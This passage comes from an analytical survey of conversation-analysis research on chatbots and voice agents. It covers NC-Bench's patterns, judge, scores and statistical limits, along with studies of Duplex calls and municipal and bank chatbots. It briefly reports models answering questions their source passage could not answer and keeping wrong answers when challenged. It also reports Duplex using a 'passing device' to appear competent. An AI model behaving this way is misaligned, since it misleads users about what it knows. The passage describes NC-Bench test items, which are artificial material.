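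The largest change is from describing what people do to prescribing what an agent should do. In Schegloff and Sacks's account, the speaker who says the first "goodbye" proposes that the conversation end with the next turn. Moore advises designers to treat a user's "goodbye" as a pre-closing instead, so that the agent can bring up one last topic before "losing the user". The agent might ask for the user's name, mention a promotion or, as Alma does, ask, "Did you find what you were looking for?" People who reopen a conversation this late usually mark it with something like "Oh by the way", whereas Moore's rule makes reopening routine. The rule uses terms from conversation analysis, but it serves the company's interest in another turn, and Schegloff and Sacks's recordings give no reason to adopt it.

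Other choices are matters of taste. In the sequence abort pattern, the system acknowledges a user's "never mind", and Moore, An and Ren suggest replies such as "Suit yourself!" and "If you say so." They add that designers who think these unsuitable can use "Okay" or an empty reply. All of these fit the pattern, though a user may hear "Suit yourself!" as annoyance.

### The evidence that the patterns work

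Moore has decades of recordings as evidence that people talk in these ways, but much less evidence that a chatbot built on the patterns serves its users better. His 2018 chapter relies on working scripts, which show that the patterns can be built but not how often they succeed. In the transcript he prints, What's in Theaters, which he calls a proof of concept, handles all six navigation actions but twice fails to understand a question about where a cinema is, until the user says "never mind". The measures could have supplied some evidence, but Moore applied them only to the artificial conversations. The chapter has no results from user experiments or figures from a deployed service.

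Moore, An and Ren's 2023 article includes a comparison with a chatbot they call a "reduced features buddy". They say in a note that, for the part of the study about socialising, they could have made this chatbot lead the conversation by starting a new topic after every reply, as many chatbots do. Users would then have discovered more content but could not have taken the lead themselves. A comparison of this kind depends on which alternative the researchers choose, and here the framework's developers chose it. Their study cannot replace tests by other groups or records of customers with real problems.

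### Who has used the library

Other designers have adopted the NCF, which suggests that they find it convenient but does not show that their users benefit. Kunneman and Hindriks (2022), in *A Sequence-Based Dialog Management Framework for Co-Regulated Dialog*, observe that the NCF guides designers but does not specify how a program should manage the patterns. They built an engine called SUPPLE to manage them. It stores each pattern as a list of who does what, and it can open one pattern inside another when the user asks something unexpected. Their example is a cooking assistant that reads out a recipe step by step, answers questions along the way and keeps an agenda so it can return to the recipe. They keep the patterns short because short ones have fewer variants and the engine can combine them.

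*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) uses the patterns in workshops. Developers and outside stakeholders, working in separate groups, draft dialogues that reflect values they have discussed. They use extracts from the NCF to help them write dialogues that developers can implement.

OpenDialog, which makes a platform for building chatbots, has published its own pattern library. According to OpenDialog's *A "Read Me" for this Library*, the division between patterns for saying things and patterns for managing the interaction draws on Moore and Arar. Designers can copy many of the patterns as templates. OpenDialog's *About this Library* traces the idea of a pattern language to the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted designers to learn from how people use buildings and towns. It also lists blog posts, existing products and personal experience among the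 library's sources. Some templates may therefore be based on what other chatbots do, not on recordings of human conversation.

These projects all depend on somebody writing patterns into the system. In the TechTarget interview about conversational UX design, Moore said he expected this to change. Once systems learned to converse from data, they would need a teacher or trainer more than a designer. Moore and his co-authors have since turned part of the library into a test for language models, whose replies no designer writes in advance.

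## NC-Bench, a test of language models built on the library

NC-Bench covers 14 of the library's patterns. In each test, Moore and colleagues score only the type of action the model performs in its next turn.

### From a pattern to a score

For each pattern they chose, Moore and colleagues wrote at least 20 examples on different subjects. They took everyday topics from DailyDialog, an existing collection of English dialogues, and passages from Wikipedia, and made up 20 business scenarios, such as opening an account or recommending a hotel. They then deleted the agent's last turn from each example for the model under test to supply.

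One item begins with a system instruction, which is given before the conversation starts and tells the model how to behave. It asks the model to roleplay "an ordinary conversation" and to keep its turn to about one sentence. In the conversation so far, the user has asked how an index fund differs from a mutual fund, and the agent has replied that index funds are passively managed, while most other mutual funds are actively managed. The user then asks, "What does passively managed mean?" To pass, the model has to define the phrase. It would fail if it only gave an example, such as a well-known passively managed fund.

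All the models continue the same transcripts, which makes their results easier to compare. But because the model did not write the agent's earlier turn, it may have to explain or repeat a sentence that it would never have written.

A second language model, Mistral Large, then acts as the judge. It receives the whole transcript and a list of labels with definitions. It is told to label only the agent's last turn, sentence by sentence, to label a blank turn as silence, and to give no reasons. Fixed rules then convert the labels into a pass or a fail, depending on which labels Moore and colleagues accept for that pattern.

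| The user's last turn | Labels that pass | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence closer, such as "okay", "thanks", "haha" or "too bad" | Acknowledgement, assessment, receipt of thanks, pre-closing, new topic, non-verbal response (such as a described smile), silence | Another answer or explanation |
| A repeat request, such as "What did you say?" or "I didn't hear you" | Full repeat, partial repeat | The same point in different words |

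The list for repeats is stricter than the list for closers. In the example of the repeat pattern, an agent says that it is really into K-pop right now. The user asks what it said, and the agent answers, "I said I'm really into K-pop right now!" An agent that answered that it loves Korean pop music at the moment would fail, because the label for a repeat requires the same words. People repeat themselves a little more loosely. In Kendrick's recordings, James added "in here" when he repeated his remark for Kerry, and a judge would have to decide whether such a turn was still a repeat.

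### The three sets

The basic set has nine patterns with 20 items each. In three patterns, the model has to answer a first question, a follow-up such as "What about tomorrow?", or a question the user has corrected ("No, I mean the balance of my savings account"). In four, it has to repair the agent's last answer by repeating it, paraphrasing it, defining a term in it or giving an example. In the other two, the user closes the sequence or abandons it with something like "never mind".

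The document set also has 180 items and mostly the same patterns, but each system instruction includes a passage of text. Developers often set up chatbots this way, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so that the model answers from a chosen document instead of from its training. The instruction tells the model to say some version of "I don't know" if the passage does not contain the answer, and one pattern consists entirely of questions that the passage cannot answer. In one item, the passage describes Mikhail Gorbachev's first weeks as Soviet leader. The user asks about his top priority, hears that it was to revive the economy, and then asks, "What about the military?" The passage touches on this by mentioning the defence minister's promotion.

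The complex request set has 360 items in which the agent needs several details before it can help. The life insurance exchange belongs to this set. In another item, the model's system instruction is to play a used car salesman who must ask for the type of car, the fuel and the price range, one at a time. The shopper wants an electric sedan for under thirty thousand. The salesman has none, and the shopper says, "Never mind."

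The model can pass this item by acknowledging the turn, apologising, staying silent, checking whether there is anything else or starting a new topic. The definition of a new topic includes "proposing an alternative course of action". A salesman who offered a hybrid might therefore pass too, although a shopper who had just given up might hear the offer as a refusal to drop the subject.

### Seven models

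Moore and colleagues tested six open models, which anyone can download, and one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The open models are a smaller and a larger version each of IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The number in each open model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each model generated one reply per item, always adding the most probable next piece of text.

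The table gives the percentage of items that each model passed. The figures for the open models are averages of their scores on the individual patterns, weighted by the number of items.

| Model | Basic | Document | Complex request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.1 | 86.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 85.0 | 75.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 85.6 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 75.6 |
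| Granite-3.3-2B | 81.7 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

No model led on all three sets. Qwen2.5-3B came top or joint top on two and last on the third. The smallest model, Granite-3.3-2B, led on complex requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much larger than the others, according to Moore and colleagues, but it finished in the middle on the basic and complex sets and one item behind the leader on the document set.

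The leader on the document set has changed since an earlier version of the paper, which put Granite-3.3-8B first with 77.8 per cent and gave Qwen2.5-3B 75.6. Each of the set's nine patterns has 20 items, so a model's total should be the plain average of its nine scores. Qwen2.5-3B's nine scores in the earlier version already averaged 86.1, its total in the latest version. The change therefore seems to come from corrected arithmetic, not from a change in how the models performed. Several other totals rose for the same reason, including every total on the basic set. Anyone who quotes NC-Bench scores should check which version they come from.

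### Where the models fail

The models did worst when the user asked them to repeat something. Across all three sets, they passed 21.2 per cent of these items, and in 71 per cent of the failures they paraphrased instead of repeating. Both Granite models failed all 20 repeat requests in the document set, and Llama-3.2-3B failed all 40 in the complex set. Qwen2.5-3B passed 75 per cent in the basic set and 65 per cent in the document set, but only 10 per cent in the complex set. Together, the six open models passed 111 of 480, or 23 per cent. If the 21.2 per cent figure counts every item equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed about 8 of its 80.

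Language models can easily copy a sentence that is already in the conversation, so they probably treat "What did you say?" as a sign that the user did not understand. That would often be a reasonable guess in a typed chat but a poor one in a spoken exchange, and the system instructions tell the model to act as if it were having an ordinary conversation.

The six open models had trouble with sequence closers, of the kind seen in the Wittgenstein exchange, and passed 72 per cent of these items. The Llama models passed only 55 and 60 per cent in the basic set, and Moore and colleagues found that these models tended to elaborate on the previous answer. They suggest that developers may have caused this by training models to be "helpful" and give more than a minimal answer. Qwen2.5-3B passed all 40 closers in the basic and document sets but only 12 of the 20 in the complex set, so a model that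 responds correctly to "thanks" in one setting may not do so in another. Llama-3.2-3B also had difficulty when a user abandoned a request, failing 16 of the 20 "never mind" items in the document set.

When the passage did not contain the answer, the open models passed between 20 and 65 per cent of the time, and their usual mistake was to answer anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 85 per cent of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that it benefited from more intensive training on human feedback, but the models also differ in size and other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. This pattern also has less to do with sequences than the others do, because the model has to notice that a fact is missing from a document and follow an instruction to say so.

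Some models fail mostly on these few patterns. Granite-3.3-8B failed 40 items in the document set, and 36 of them were repeat requests or questions whose answers were not in the passage.

In the complex set, the models were generally good at asking for missing details, but they did not always ask for the ones listed in the instruction. The judge passes only questions about listed details. For example, a car salesman who asked about mileage would fail because the instruction does not list it, though many buyers would think the question sensible. When the user corrected a request, models also kept asking for details they already had instead of acting on the correction. Qwen2.5-3B passed 35 per cent of these corrections, while Granite-3.3-2B passed 95 per cent.

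Moore and colleagues conclude that the models have learned many basic conversational patterns, probably in pre-training, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. They suspect that some of the failures come from the system instructions, settings and fine-tuning that developers apply afterwards. This is plausible, but they tested only models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Running the same items on a model before and after fine-tuning would test this more directly.

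### Passing without helping

Some patterns are easy to pass. After an ordinary question, the accepted labels include an answer, a failure to answer with an excuse, and a request to repeat or explain the question. This is reasonable, because people recognisably respond in all these ways. But a model that said "I'm sorry, I don't know" to everything would pass every question, follow-up and correction in the basic and document sets. It would also pass the recommendations and corrections in the complex set, for a total of about 200 of the 720 items. A model that never replied at all would pass the 120 items in which the user closes or abandons a sequence.

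None of the seven models behaves like this, but the loose criteria explain why nearly all of them scored 100 per cent on plain questions. Those questions do little to distinguish the models. They also raise every total, so a model that scored 91 per cent on the basic set may have handled a smaller share of the difficult moments well.

Moore and colleagues would reply that NC-Bench is meant to be narrow. They describe it as a controlled diagnostic and compare it to testing a component before the whole system. A developer's tests of content would catch a model that always claimed ignorance. This is a fair defence of the accepted labels, but it is harder to reconcile with the benchmark's stated aim of finding out how well generative AI can converse as humans do.

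### How much the differences mean

Most patterns have only 20 items per set, so their scores are imprecise. A model that passes 15 of 20 scores 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 53 to 89 per cent. The two Llama models' scores on basic closers, 55 and 60 per cent, differ by a single item.

The totals are more precise but still close together. On the basic set, Qwen2.5-3B passed 164 items and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 153. Moore and colleagues describe Qwen's score as well above Claude's. If two models were equally good and each took its own random sample of 180 items, a gap at least this wide would appear about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that one is better. Because both models took the same items, an item-by-item comparison could be more precise, and it would show whether Qwen's 11 extra passes came from one pattern or many.

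On complex requests, the second, third and fourth models passed 273, 272 and 271 of 360. Their order means nothing.

The evidence about particular weaknesses is stronger. Chance is unlikely to explain 119 passes in 560 repeat requests, or the gap on closers in the first two sets, where Qwen2.5-3B passed 40 out of 40 and Llama-3.2-3B passed 20. A developer can therefore learn more from NC-Bench about what to fix in a model than about which model to choose.

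### Checking the judge

The scores also depend on whether the judge's labels are right. To check them, Moore and colleagues drew 60 replies, 20 from each set, taking more from the patterns that models failed most often. One person labelled these replies without seeing the judge's labels, and a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, also labelled them.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The person and the judge chose the same label for 47 of the 60 replies (kappa 0.75) and agreed on pass or fail for 57 (kappa 0.90). Moore and colleagues argue that agreement on pass or fail matters more, because two raters can choose different labels that lead to the same score. This happened in ten of the 13 label disagreements. The Llama judge did about as well, with a kappa of 0.82 on labels and 0.90 on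 pass or fail.

These results are good, but the check was small. Agreement on 57 of 60 replies has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 86 to 98 per cent. At the observed rate, the judge would misgrade about nine items in a set of 180, while the top two models on the document set were one item apart. These errors matter less if they affect all models equally, but a judge might misgrade one model's style more often than another's, and 60 replies across seven models are too few to tell. The check included eight replies to repeat requests, eight to closers and only two to preliminaries.

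With only one annotator, the check also cannot show whether people would agree on the labels. A second person might have judged differently whether "Happy to help! Index funds are cheap, too" counts as a receipt of thanks or as further explanation. The check does not test the accepted labels either, which Moore and colleagues took as given. If they were wrong to reject a paraphrase after "What did you say?", the judge would consistently repeat the mistake.

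### People did not take the test

NC-Bench has no human baseline. Nobody gave the 720 unfinished conversations to people and scored their replies in the same way, so it is unclear what a competent speaker would score. For example, if people tend to reword a sentence when asked to repeat it, they might do worse than expected on repeat requests, and a model's score of 30 per cent would look less like a defect.

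Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, used a language model to look for ten kinds of awkward behaviour, such as misunderstandings and interruptions, in real meetings and debates and in conversations simulated by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4. With simple instructions, the simulated conversations contained far less of this behaviour than the real ones. More elaborate instructions sometimes produced too little of it and sometimes too much, and fine-tuning on human conversations could lead models to overdo a few habits, such as repetition. The study concerns models that stand in for people in simulations, rather than models that answer customers. But its results illustrate that real talk is less orderly than a library of patterns, so conforming perfectly to the library would not be especially human.

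The test items are also written rather than recorded, so Sacks's objection to invented examples applies to them too. They are in English and require a single turn from the model. A user in NC-Bench who wants a repeat says so in recognisable words, whereas Bonnie and Jim needed several turns to discover that they had misunderstood each other. English items also cannot show how a model would treat a Tzeltal speaker's repetition of an answer.

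The 14 patterns are about an eighth of the library. Besides storytelling, Moore and colleagues may add patterns for talk that refers to physical objects ("look at this"), and they invite other researchers to contribute.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread problems with construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it claims to. They propose using language models to check benchmarks for customer service agents. One of their measures is the share of a company's rules that at least three tasks challenge, for example by having a customer ask for something the rules forbid. NC-Bench would do well on a similar measure for the patterns it covers, each of which has at least 20 items, but badly for the library as a whole. Koren and colleagues also relied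 on a single annotator, who rated 50 tasks, so the small check on NC-Bench's judge is not unusual.

### No results for newer models

Nobody appears to have published NC-Bench scores for any frontier model released in 2026. The newest model with a score is Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly small models and say that testing larger ones would show whether the same gaps remain. Haiku's middling results are a reason not to assume that more capable models would do better, but results from one model are weak evidence.

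Anyone with access to a model can run the test. IBM's *Natural Conversation Benchmarks (NC-Bench)*, the project's code repository, provides the test items and the scripts to generate replies, judge them and add up the scores. It has no leaderboard. Its example commands use GPT-4o as the judge instead of Mistral Large, so new results may not be directly comparable with the published ones. In the validation check, the two judges disagreed on whether four of the 60 replies passed.

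Searching for newer NC-Bench scores can also mislead, because NC Bench (2026) is an unrelated test of fiction writing. In one run from March 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had to write a scene in a small-town bakery without saying who was speaking.

### Tests with longer conversations

NC-Bench cannot test how a model deals with its own mistakes, because someone else wrote the agent's earlier turns. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* tests this by having each model answer a question and then challenging the answer. The questions were 2,511 mathematical word problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. The five models got 85 to 98 per cent of the solvable problems right, but on the unsolvable ones they recognised that they could not give a number only 18 to 45 per cent of the time.

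The challenges came in three forms. One was "Are you sure?", and another stated the model's answer and asked if it was correct. The last was "Shouldn't it be 36?", although 36 was not the right answer to any of the problems. The five models produced more than 76,000 replies to these challenges.

GPT-4o initially answered 97 per cent of the solvable problems correctly, and a DeepSeek model answered 95 per cent correctly. When challenged, GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers, but also over 70 per cent of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected between 62 and 70 per cent of its wrong answers, but kept only 57 to 69 per cent of its correct ones. A user would learn little from asking either model "Are you sure?", and a test of single turns would not have revealed the difference between the models. Mathematical problems make such a study possible because their answers can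 be checked, which is not true of much of ordinary conversation.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take speech as input. Gosai and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, collected 452 conversations with 47 speakers, about 15 hours of unscripted user speech. Each conversation lasts three to eight turns. As in NC-Bench, every model receives the same history and a language model judges only its final reply. They use a shared history because, if each model built its own, a small difference in an early reply could leave the next recorded user turn making no sense. Unlike Moore and colleagues, they score content. Contributors wrote a checklist for each conversation, and a reply must satisfy every item to pass.

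One part of the spoken test concerns people who correct themselves while they are talking, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." This is the earliest opportunity for repair that Schegloff and colleagues described. Models passed an average of 18 per cent of the items that involved these corrections. NC-Bench cannot include such corrections, since people who type generally delete a mistake before sending. Its self-correction pattern covers only users who correct themselves in a new turn, after the agent has answered.

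The low scores are partly a result of how Gosai and colleagues collected the conversations. Contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake of the intended kind, then stopped. The test therefore consists of cases that at least one model had already failed, and its scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Moore and colleagues did not select items this way, so the 18 per cent is not comparable with the 85 to 100 per cent that the open models scored on self-correction in the basic set.

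The spoken test is stronger on measurement than NC-Bench. *AudioMultiChallenge*, Scale AI's public leaderboard for the test, reports a kappa of about 0.87 between the judge and human annotators over 1,712 decisions, compared with 60 decisions for NC-Bench. It also gives a margin of error with every score. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 54.65 ± 4.57 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.90 ± 4.58 per cent. Because the two ranges overlap, Scale AI ranks both models first. Under the same rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 would share first place on all three NC-Bench sets.

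Neither of these tests checks whether a model asks for a repeat when it needs one. *Pardon?* does, using its masked questions, and its scoring would also give a low score to a model that asked all the time. It scores each model separately on intact and masked questions. On masked questions, asking about the missing part earns full marks and a generic refusal earns half. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either score is low. On a set of conversational questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77 per cent of the intact ones correctly but scored only 1 out of 100 on the masked ones, for a combined score of 2. NC-Bench simply adds up the scores of different patterns, so a model can make up for failing every repeat request by answering plain questions.

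Gemini 2.5 had the best combined score on the conversational questions, 77 out of 100. On another set, with longer recordings and worse sound, its combined score fell to 19, mainly because its score for masked questions dropped from 63 to 11. A model may therefore ask for repair in one setting and guess in another. Similarly, Qwen2.5-3B recognised closers in a chat about facts but missed them in a sales conversation.

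## Transcripts of machines in calls, homes and chats

NC-Bench ends with the model's reply, so it doesn't show how a user would have taken it. A recording of a real exchange includes the user's next turn. If a caller repeats a question or hangs up, analysts can use that as evidence of how the caller took the reply, just as Schegloff used Bonnie's response as evidence that she heard "What gun." as a refusal. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies of people dealing with robots, voice assistants and other machines, and found that the studies concentrated on openings and closings, miscommunication, and non-verbal conduct.

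### A test made from telephone calls

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an automated agent that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. The audience applauded when it said "um". Google has since withdrawn Duplex. In *The conversational action test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) used its calls to develop a test for such agents. The test assesses whether each action in a call works as it normally does in calls of that kind, whereas judges in popular versions of the Turing test decide whether they are dealing with a person. A human caller could therefore take the Conversational Action Test too.

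| Step | What Albert and colleagues did with Duplex |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a setting that conversation analysts have studied | They chose routine service calls |
| 2. Collect recordings of the party under test | They found five complete Duplex calls and several fragments |
| 3. Collect recordings of normal practice in a similar setting | They drew on about 500 of their own recordings of service calls between people, and on older collections |
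| 4. Transcribe and analyse both | They marked pauses, overlaps, stress and pitch |
| 5. Choose practices to compare | They chose openings, a second "hello?", "um" and repair |
| 6. Ask whether the tested party uses each practice competently and whether others treat it as a competent participant | They found that Duplex mostly did, but that its repairs were imprecise |
| 7. Note problems that designers could work on | They pointed to repairs that miss the trouble |

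In the fifth step, which takes the most work, the analyst defines each practice, sets criteria for it that anyone can observe in a transcript, reviews earlier research on it, and then compares the two sets of recordings. The analyst describes how the practice went but does not score it.

An opening meets the criterion if the caller returns any greeting and then gives the reason for the call. Duplex did this when a salon receptionist asked how she could help. It said, "Hi. I'm calling to book a women's haircut for a client." People calling a vet or a doctor's surgery opened in much the same way.

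The second practice is the extra "hello?" that callers use when they get no answer or don't hear one. The policeman's "Hello" to the silent Red Cross was an early example. Albert and colleagues count it as successful if the other person answers again and the call restarts. In three calls, Duplex said "Hello?" about 0.8 seconds after somebody answered the telephone. Each time the person said hello again, once adding "what's up man", and Duplex then gave its reason for calling.

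By that criterion Duplex passed, but in two of the three calls the person answering had already offered to help, and Duplex said "Hello?" as if nobody had answered. Albert and colleagues call this a "passing device", a way to get through a stretch of talk that might expose a lack of competence. They compare it with Lenny, a program that wastes telemarketers' time by playing 16 recorded turns in the voice of an elderly man. Lenny has no speech recognition and only detects when the caller has stopped talking, yet its "hello? are you there?" often restarts the call too. A system can therefore meet this criterion without understanding a word, much as a model could pass many NC-Bench items by always claiming ignorance.

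### Where Duplex put its "um"

Google's developers said that Duplex used "um" and drawn-out sounds to cover processing delays. Schegloff had found that people on the telephone often say "uh" or "um" just before the reason for the call, even when they have no trouble speaking. One man who rang the police said "uh" three times in his request. The operator interrupted him, and when he started again he kept the "uh" at the beginning and dropped the other two.

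Duplex says "um" just before its request in five of the seven openings that Albert and colleagues print. In one of these, a call to a restaurant, Duplex first announces that it is calling to make a reservation, that it is Google's automated booking service, and that it will record the call. After 0.7 seconds it says "um" and asks for a table on Tuesday the twenty-first. A rule that put "um" after every greeting would have placed it before the announcement. Duplex placed it before the request, where a person would be likely to put it.

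Albert and colleagues suggest that machine learning may have picked up this little-known habit from large numbers of recorded calls. That is possible, but they had no access to the system, and the placement does not always fit. In the salon call, Duplex states its business first and says "um" afterwards, before giving the date. The researchers also mention other calls, omitted for space, in which "um" seemed out of place. They do not know how a well-placed "um" affects the listener.

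### "It's for four people"

In one call, Duplex asks to reserve a table for "Wednesday the seventh". The restaurant worker is silent for 1.8 seconds and then asks, "For seven people?" After another 1.2 seconds, Duplex replies, "Um, it's for four people." The worker says, "Four people when?" and, after a further silence, "Today? Tonight?" Duplex, talking at the same time as the worker, says next Wednesday at six.

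The worker's "For seven people?" is a candidate understanding, so Duplex only has to confirm or correct it. Duplex corrects it, the worker accepts by repeating "Four people", and the booking continues. This meets Albert and colleagues' basic criterion for repair, that the parties complete it and return to their business.

But Duplex had not mentioned how many people were coming. The only seven in its request was the date, so the worker had evidently heard the number but not what it referred to. A caller who realised this would have corrected the number and repeated the date, perhaps with "No, Wednesday the seventh, and it's for four." Duplex corrects only the number, as if the worker had guessed the party size wrong. The worker's next turn, "Four people when?", confirms that the worker had missed the date. Duplex then gives a day and a time but does not repeat "the seventh", so the worker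 still has to work out which Wednesday it means.

A judge that labels only the type of action, like the one in NC-Bench, would find nothing wrong with "it's for four people", because a correction is a proper response to a candidate understanding. The reply is also true. The fault appears only when one traces the seven in the question back to Duplex's earlier turn.

Albert and colleagues find the same lack of precision in two other repairs, but these are less convincing. Asked "Sorry, what day?", Duplex replies "For Friday, uh, May twenty-fifth". They object that this repeats the date when the question was about the day, but "what day" can ask for either, and giving both seems sensible. In the second repair, Duplex is dictating a telephone number when the listener says "wait wait wait" and asks it to start over. It begins again with "The number is", where a person might have repeated only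 the digits, but the listener says "uh huh" and evidently has no difficulty.

It is also unclear whether a person would have handled "For seven people?" better. The three human repairs that Albert and colleagues print for comparison are two confirmations and a repeated date, and none involves a mishearing like this one. People can also reply to a question without noticing the trouble behind it, as when Bonnie and Jim took several turns to clear up "What gun."

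### What a company's own recordings can show

Almost all the Duplex recordings came from Google's publicity and technical documents. Google seems to have edited them before publication, and most lack the name of the business. Albert and colleagues assumed that Duplex was the caller in all of them, although the *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that human call-centre workers made up to a quarter of such calls. They have one recording of a human Google worker booking a table, which the newspaper published, and the call's opening closely resembles Duplex's.

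A company choosing calls to advertise a product will pick ones that went well, so the smooth openings are weak evidence of how often Duplex opened a call smoothly, and more recordings chosen this way would not reveal its failure rate. The misdirected repair is more informative because it appeared in the advertising despite this selection. Google either did not notice it or did not consider it a failure, and a test that checks only whether the booking went ahead would also have missed it.

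A single recording can still show that something is possible, if the caller really was a machine. The call in which "um" follows the announcement is the strongest evidence on this point, because Duplex identifies itself as automated and the recording came from a newspaper. Analysts would need a series of calls that nobody had selected to show what Duplex usually did.

The human recordings are limited in a different way, because many are calls to vets, doctors and universities, where callers' concerns differ from those of someone booking a table. But they have the advantage of being real calls. In earlier research that Albert and colleagues cite, "mystery shoppers" rang a vet's surgery pretending to own a pet. Real owners answered the receptionist's questions fluently, while the pretenders tended to delay or answer haltingly. If people cannot imitate customers convincingly, tests with scripted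 users may also miss how customers talk.

### One caller's lead-in, three machine replies

Duplex made calls for a narrow purpose that was known from the start. A system that receives calls has to work out what the caller wants, and people often approach a request indirectly. *What is “conversational” about conversational technologies, products, and services?* (2026), by Stokoe, Albert and Pearl, examines a call to a holiday company. The customer explains why she is phoning instead of using the website, describing herself as "a lady of a certain age". The salesperson laughs along and lets her continue. The customer says she does not know what she has pressed now, and the salesperson laughs again. The customer then says, "I'm trying to do a booking."

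Her explanation is a pre-expansion, like Bonnie's "Would you do me a favour?" The salesperson laughs, which shows sympathy and also signals her to go on, and she makes the request herself.

Stokoe and her co-authors gave a lead-in of this kind to an earlier version and the 2025 version of a bank's chatbot. The earlier version directed the user to a different chat on the bank's website, or to the telephone. The 2025 version asked the user to type the message again. Neither recognised that a request was coming. They point out that banks use such chatbots partly to reduce telephone calls, so sending a customer to the telephone defeats that purpose.

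They also tried a language model from OpenAI, which did recognise what the customer was doing. It wished her good evening, told her not to worry and sympathised about websites. It suggested, "put the computer away, rest your eyes", and offered to do all the technical work by talking things through "the old-fashioned way". Finally, it asked where and when she hoped to travel.

Stokoe and her co-authors acknowledge that the model interpreted the customer correctly, but they find its reply far too long. They also point out that the salesperson let the customer get to her request, whereas the model asked for booking details before she had said she wanted to book. The model responded to her preliminary by starting a new adjacency pair.

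This difference may not always be a disadvantage. A typed exchange has no room for a quick laugh, and a customer who wants to book a holiday may be glad to start with the destination. The salesperson was also responding to a live voice, while the machines had only typed words.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A customer of a holiday company would not normally send her troubles to a bank, so the chatbot faced an odd message as well as an indirect one. The comparison includes only one reply from each version of the chatbot and one from the model, and a language model's reply changes with its instructions. An instruction like NC-Bench's, to keep to about one sentence, might have removed most of the sympathy. One of the three authors, Pearl, also works for a rival of OpenAI. In *Conversation Design and Conversational AI Meets Conversation Analysis*, a recorded discussion among the three,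 Stokoe introduces Pearl as the user experience lead on Google's Gemini. Their reading of the sequence may still be right, but the three replies only illustrate how systems can fail and can't show how often they do.

### A hundred calls in a row

Andrei Korbut's *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* uses a sample that is closer to unselected. It analyses all 100 calls that the chatbot at a large Russian city's municipal call centre received within several minutes on one day in May 2019. The chatbot picked out keywords, matched them to a list of topics and passed the caller to a human operator if it could not help. By the end of that year, it was handling about half a million calls a month.

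The chatbot opened by saying hello, introducing itself as a virtual operator and asking, "What is your question?" Silence followed in 26 per cent of the calls, and after four seconds the chatbot said, "Please, don't be silent."

Korbut finds several reasons for the silence by looking at what callers did next. One woman said "hello", waited 2.7 seconds and said a longer "hello", because she thought it was the chatbot's turn. Another breathed in and out audibly and then struggled to put her question into words. A man quietly remarked on the chatbot to somebody in the room, apparently unsure whether it was worth talking to a machine. A log that recorded only "no input" would not distinguish these callers, though each needed a different kind of help.

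The chatbot's own silences also caused trouble. It waited four seconds after a caller stopped before it spoke. One woman asked for a telephone number and heard nothing. She explained which number she needed, waited about twice as long as before, and then put the question more simply. The chatbot spoke over this last version. She had taken its silence to mean that it did not understand her, which would be reasonable with a person, since people usually answer within a fraction of a second.

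The operators had already tried to make the opening more natural by removing a beep and an announcement that told callers a robot was serving them and that they should speak after the beep. Callers still fell silent. Many also talked in ways they would hardly use with a clerk. They skipped the greeting, and one said a single word, as if typing into a search engine. Others imitated the chatbot's flat delivery so that it could recognise their speech.

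Korbut took the calls as they came, so his 26 per cent does not depend on anyone's choice of examples. But it covers only a few minutes of one day and one keyword system, and a different hour might have brought different callers. He also analyses only the openings, so his study does not show how the enquiries ended.

Korbut reports that a 2018 study by Martin Porcheron and colleagues found that silence also caused trouble for people using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa at home. Users developed various ways of dealing with it. Porcheron and colleagues also describe Alexa treating an instruction as a question. Users treated such replies as faulty output that they had to work around, and did not reconsider what they had said. Korbut responds that people also sometimes mistake one another's remarks for questions and have to correct the misunderstanding.

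### Talking near a machine that answers everything

A voice assistant at home often has more than one person within earshot. In human conversation, listeners can usually tell whether a remark is meant for them, and they know that some remarks need no reply. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines what people do when a machine cannot make these distinctions. It uses 100 video recordings of visitors with the robot Pepper in a French museum in 2022, and 11 recordings of people in Brittany using ChatGPT's voice mode in 2025.

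Pepper followed scripted rules, while ChatGPT generated its replies with a language model. But according to Rudaz and colleagues, both timed their replies in roughly the same way. Software detected speech, waited for a silence and treated it as the end of a turn that called for a response. OpenAI had not published how ChatGPT's voice mode worked, so Rudaz and colleagues inferred this from the company's developer documentation and users' complaints.

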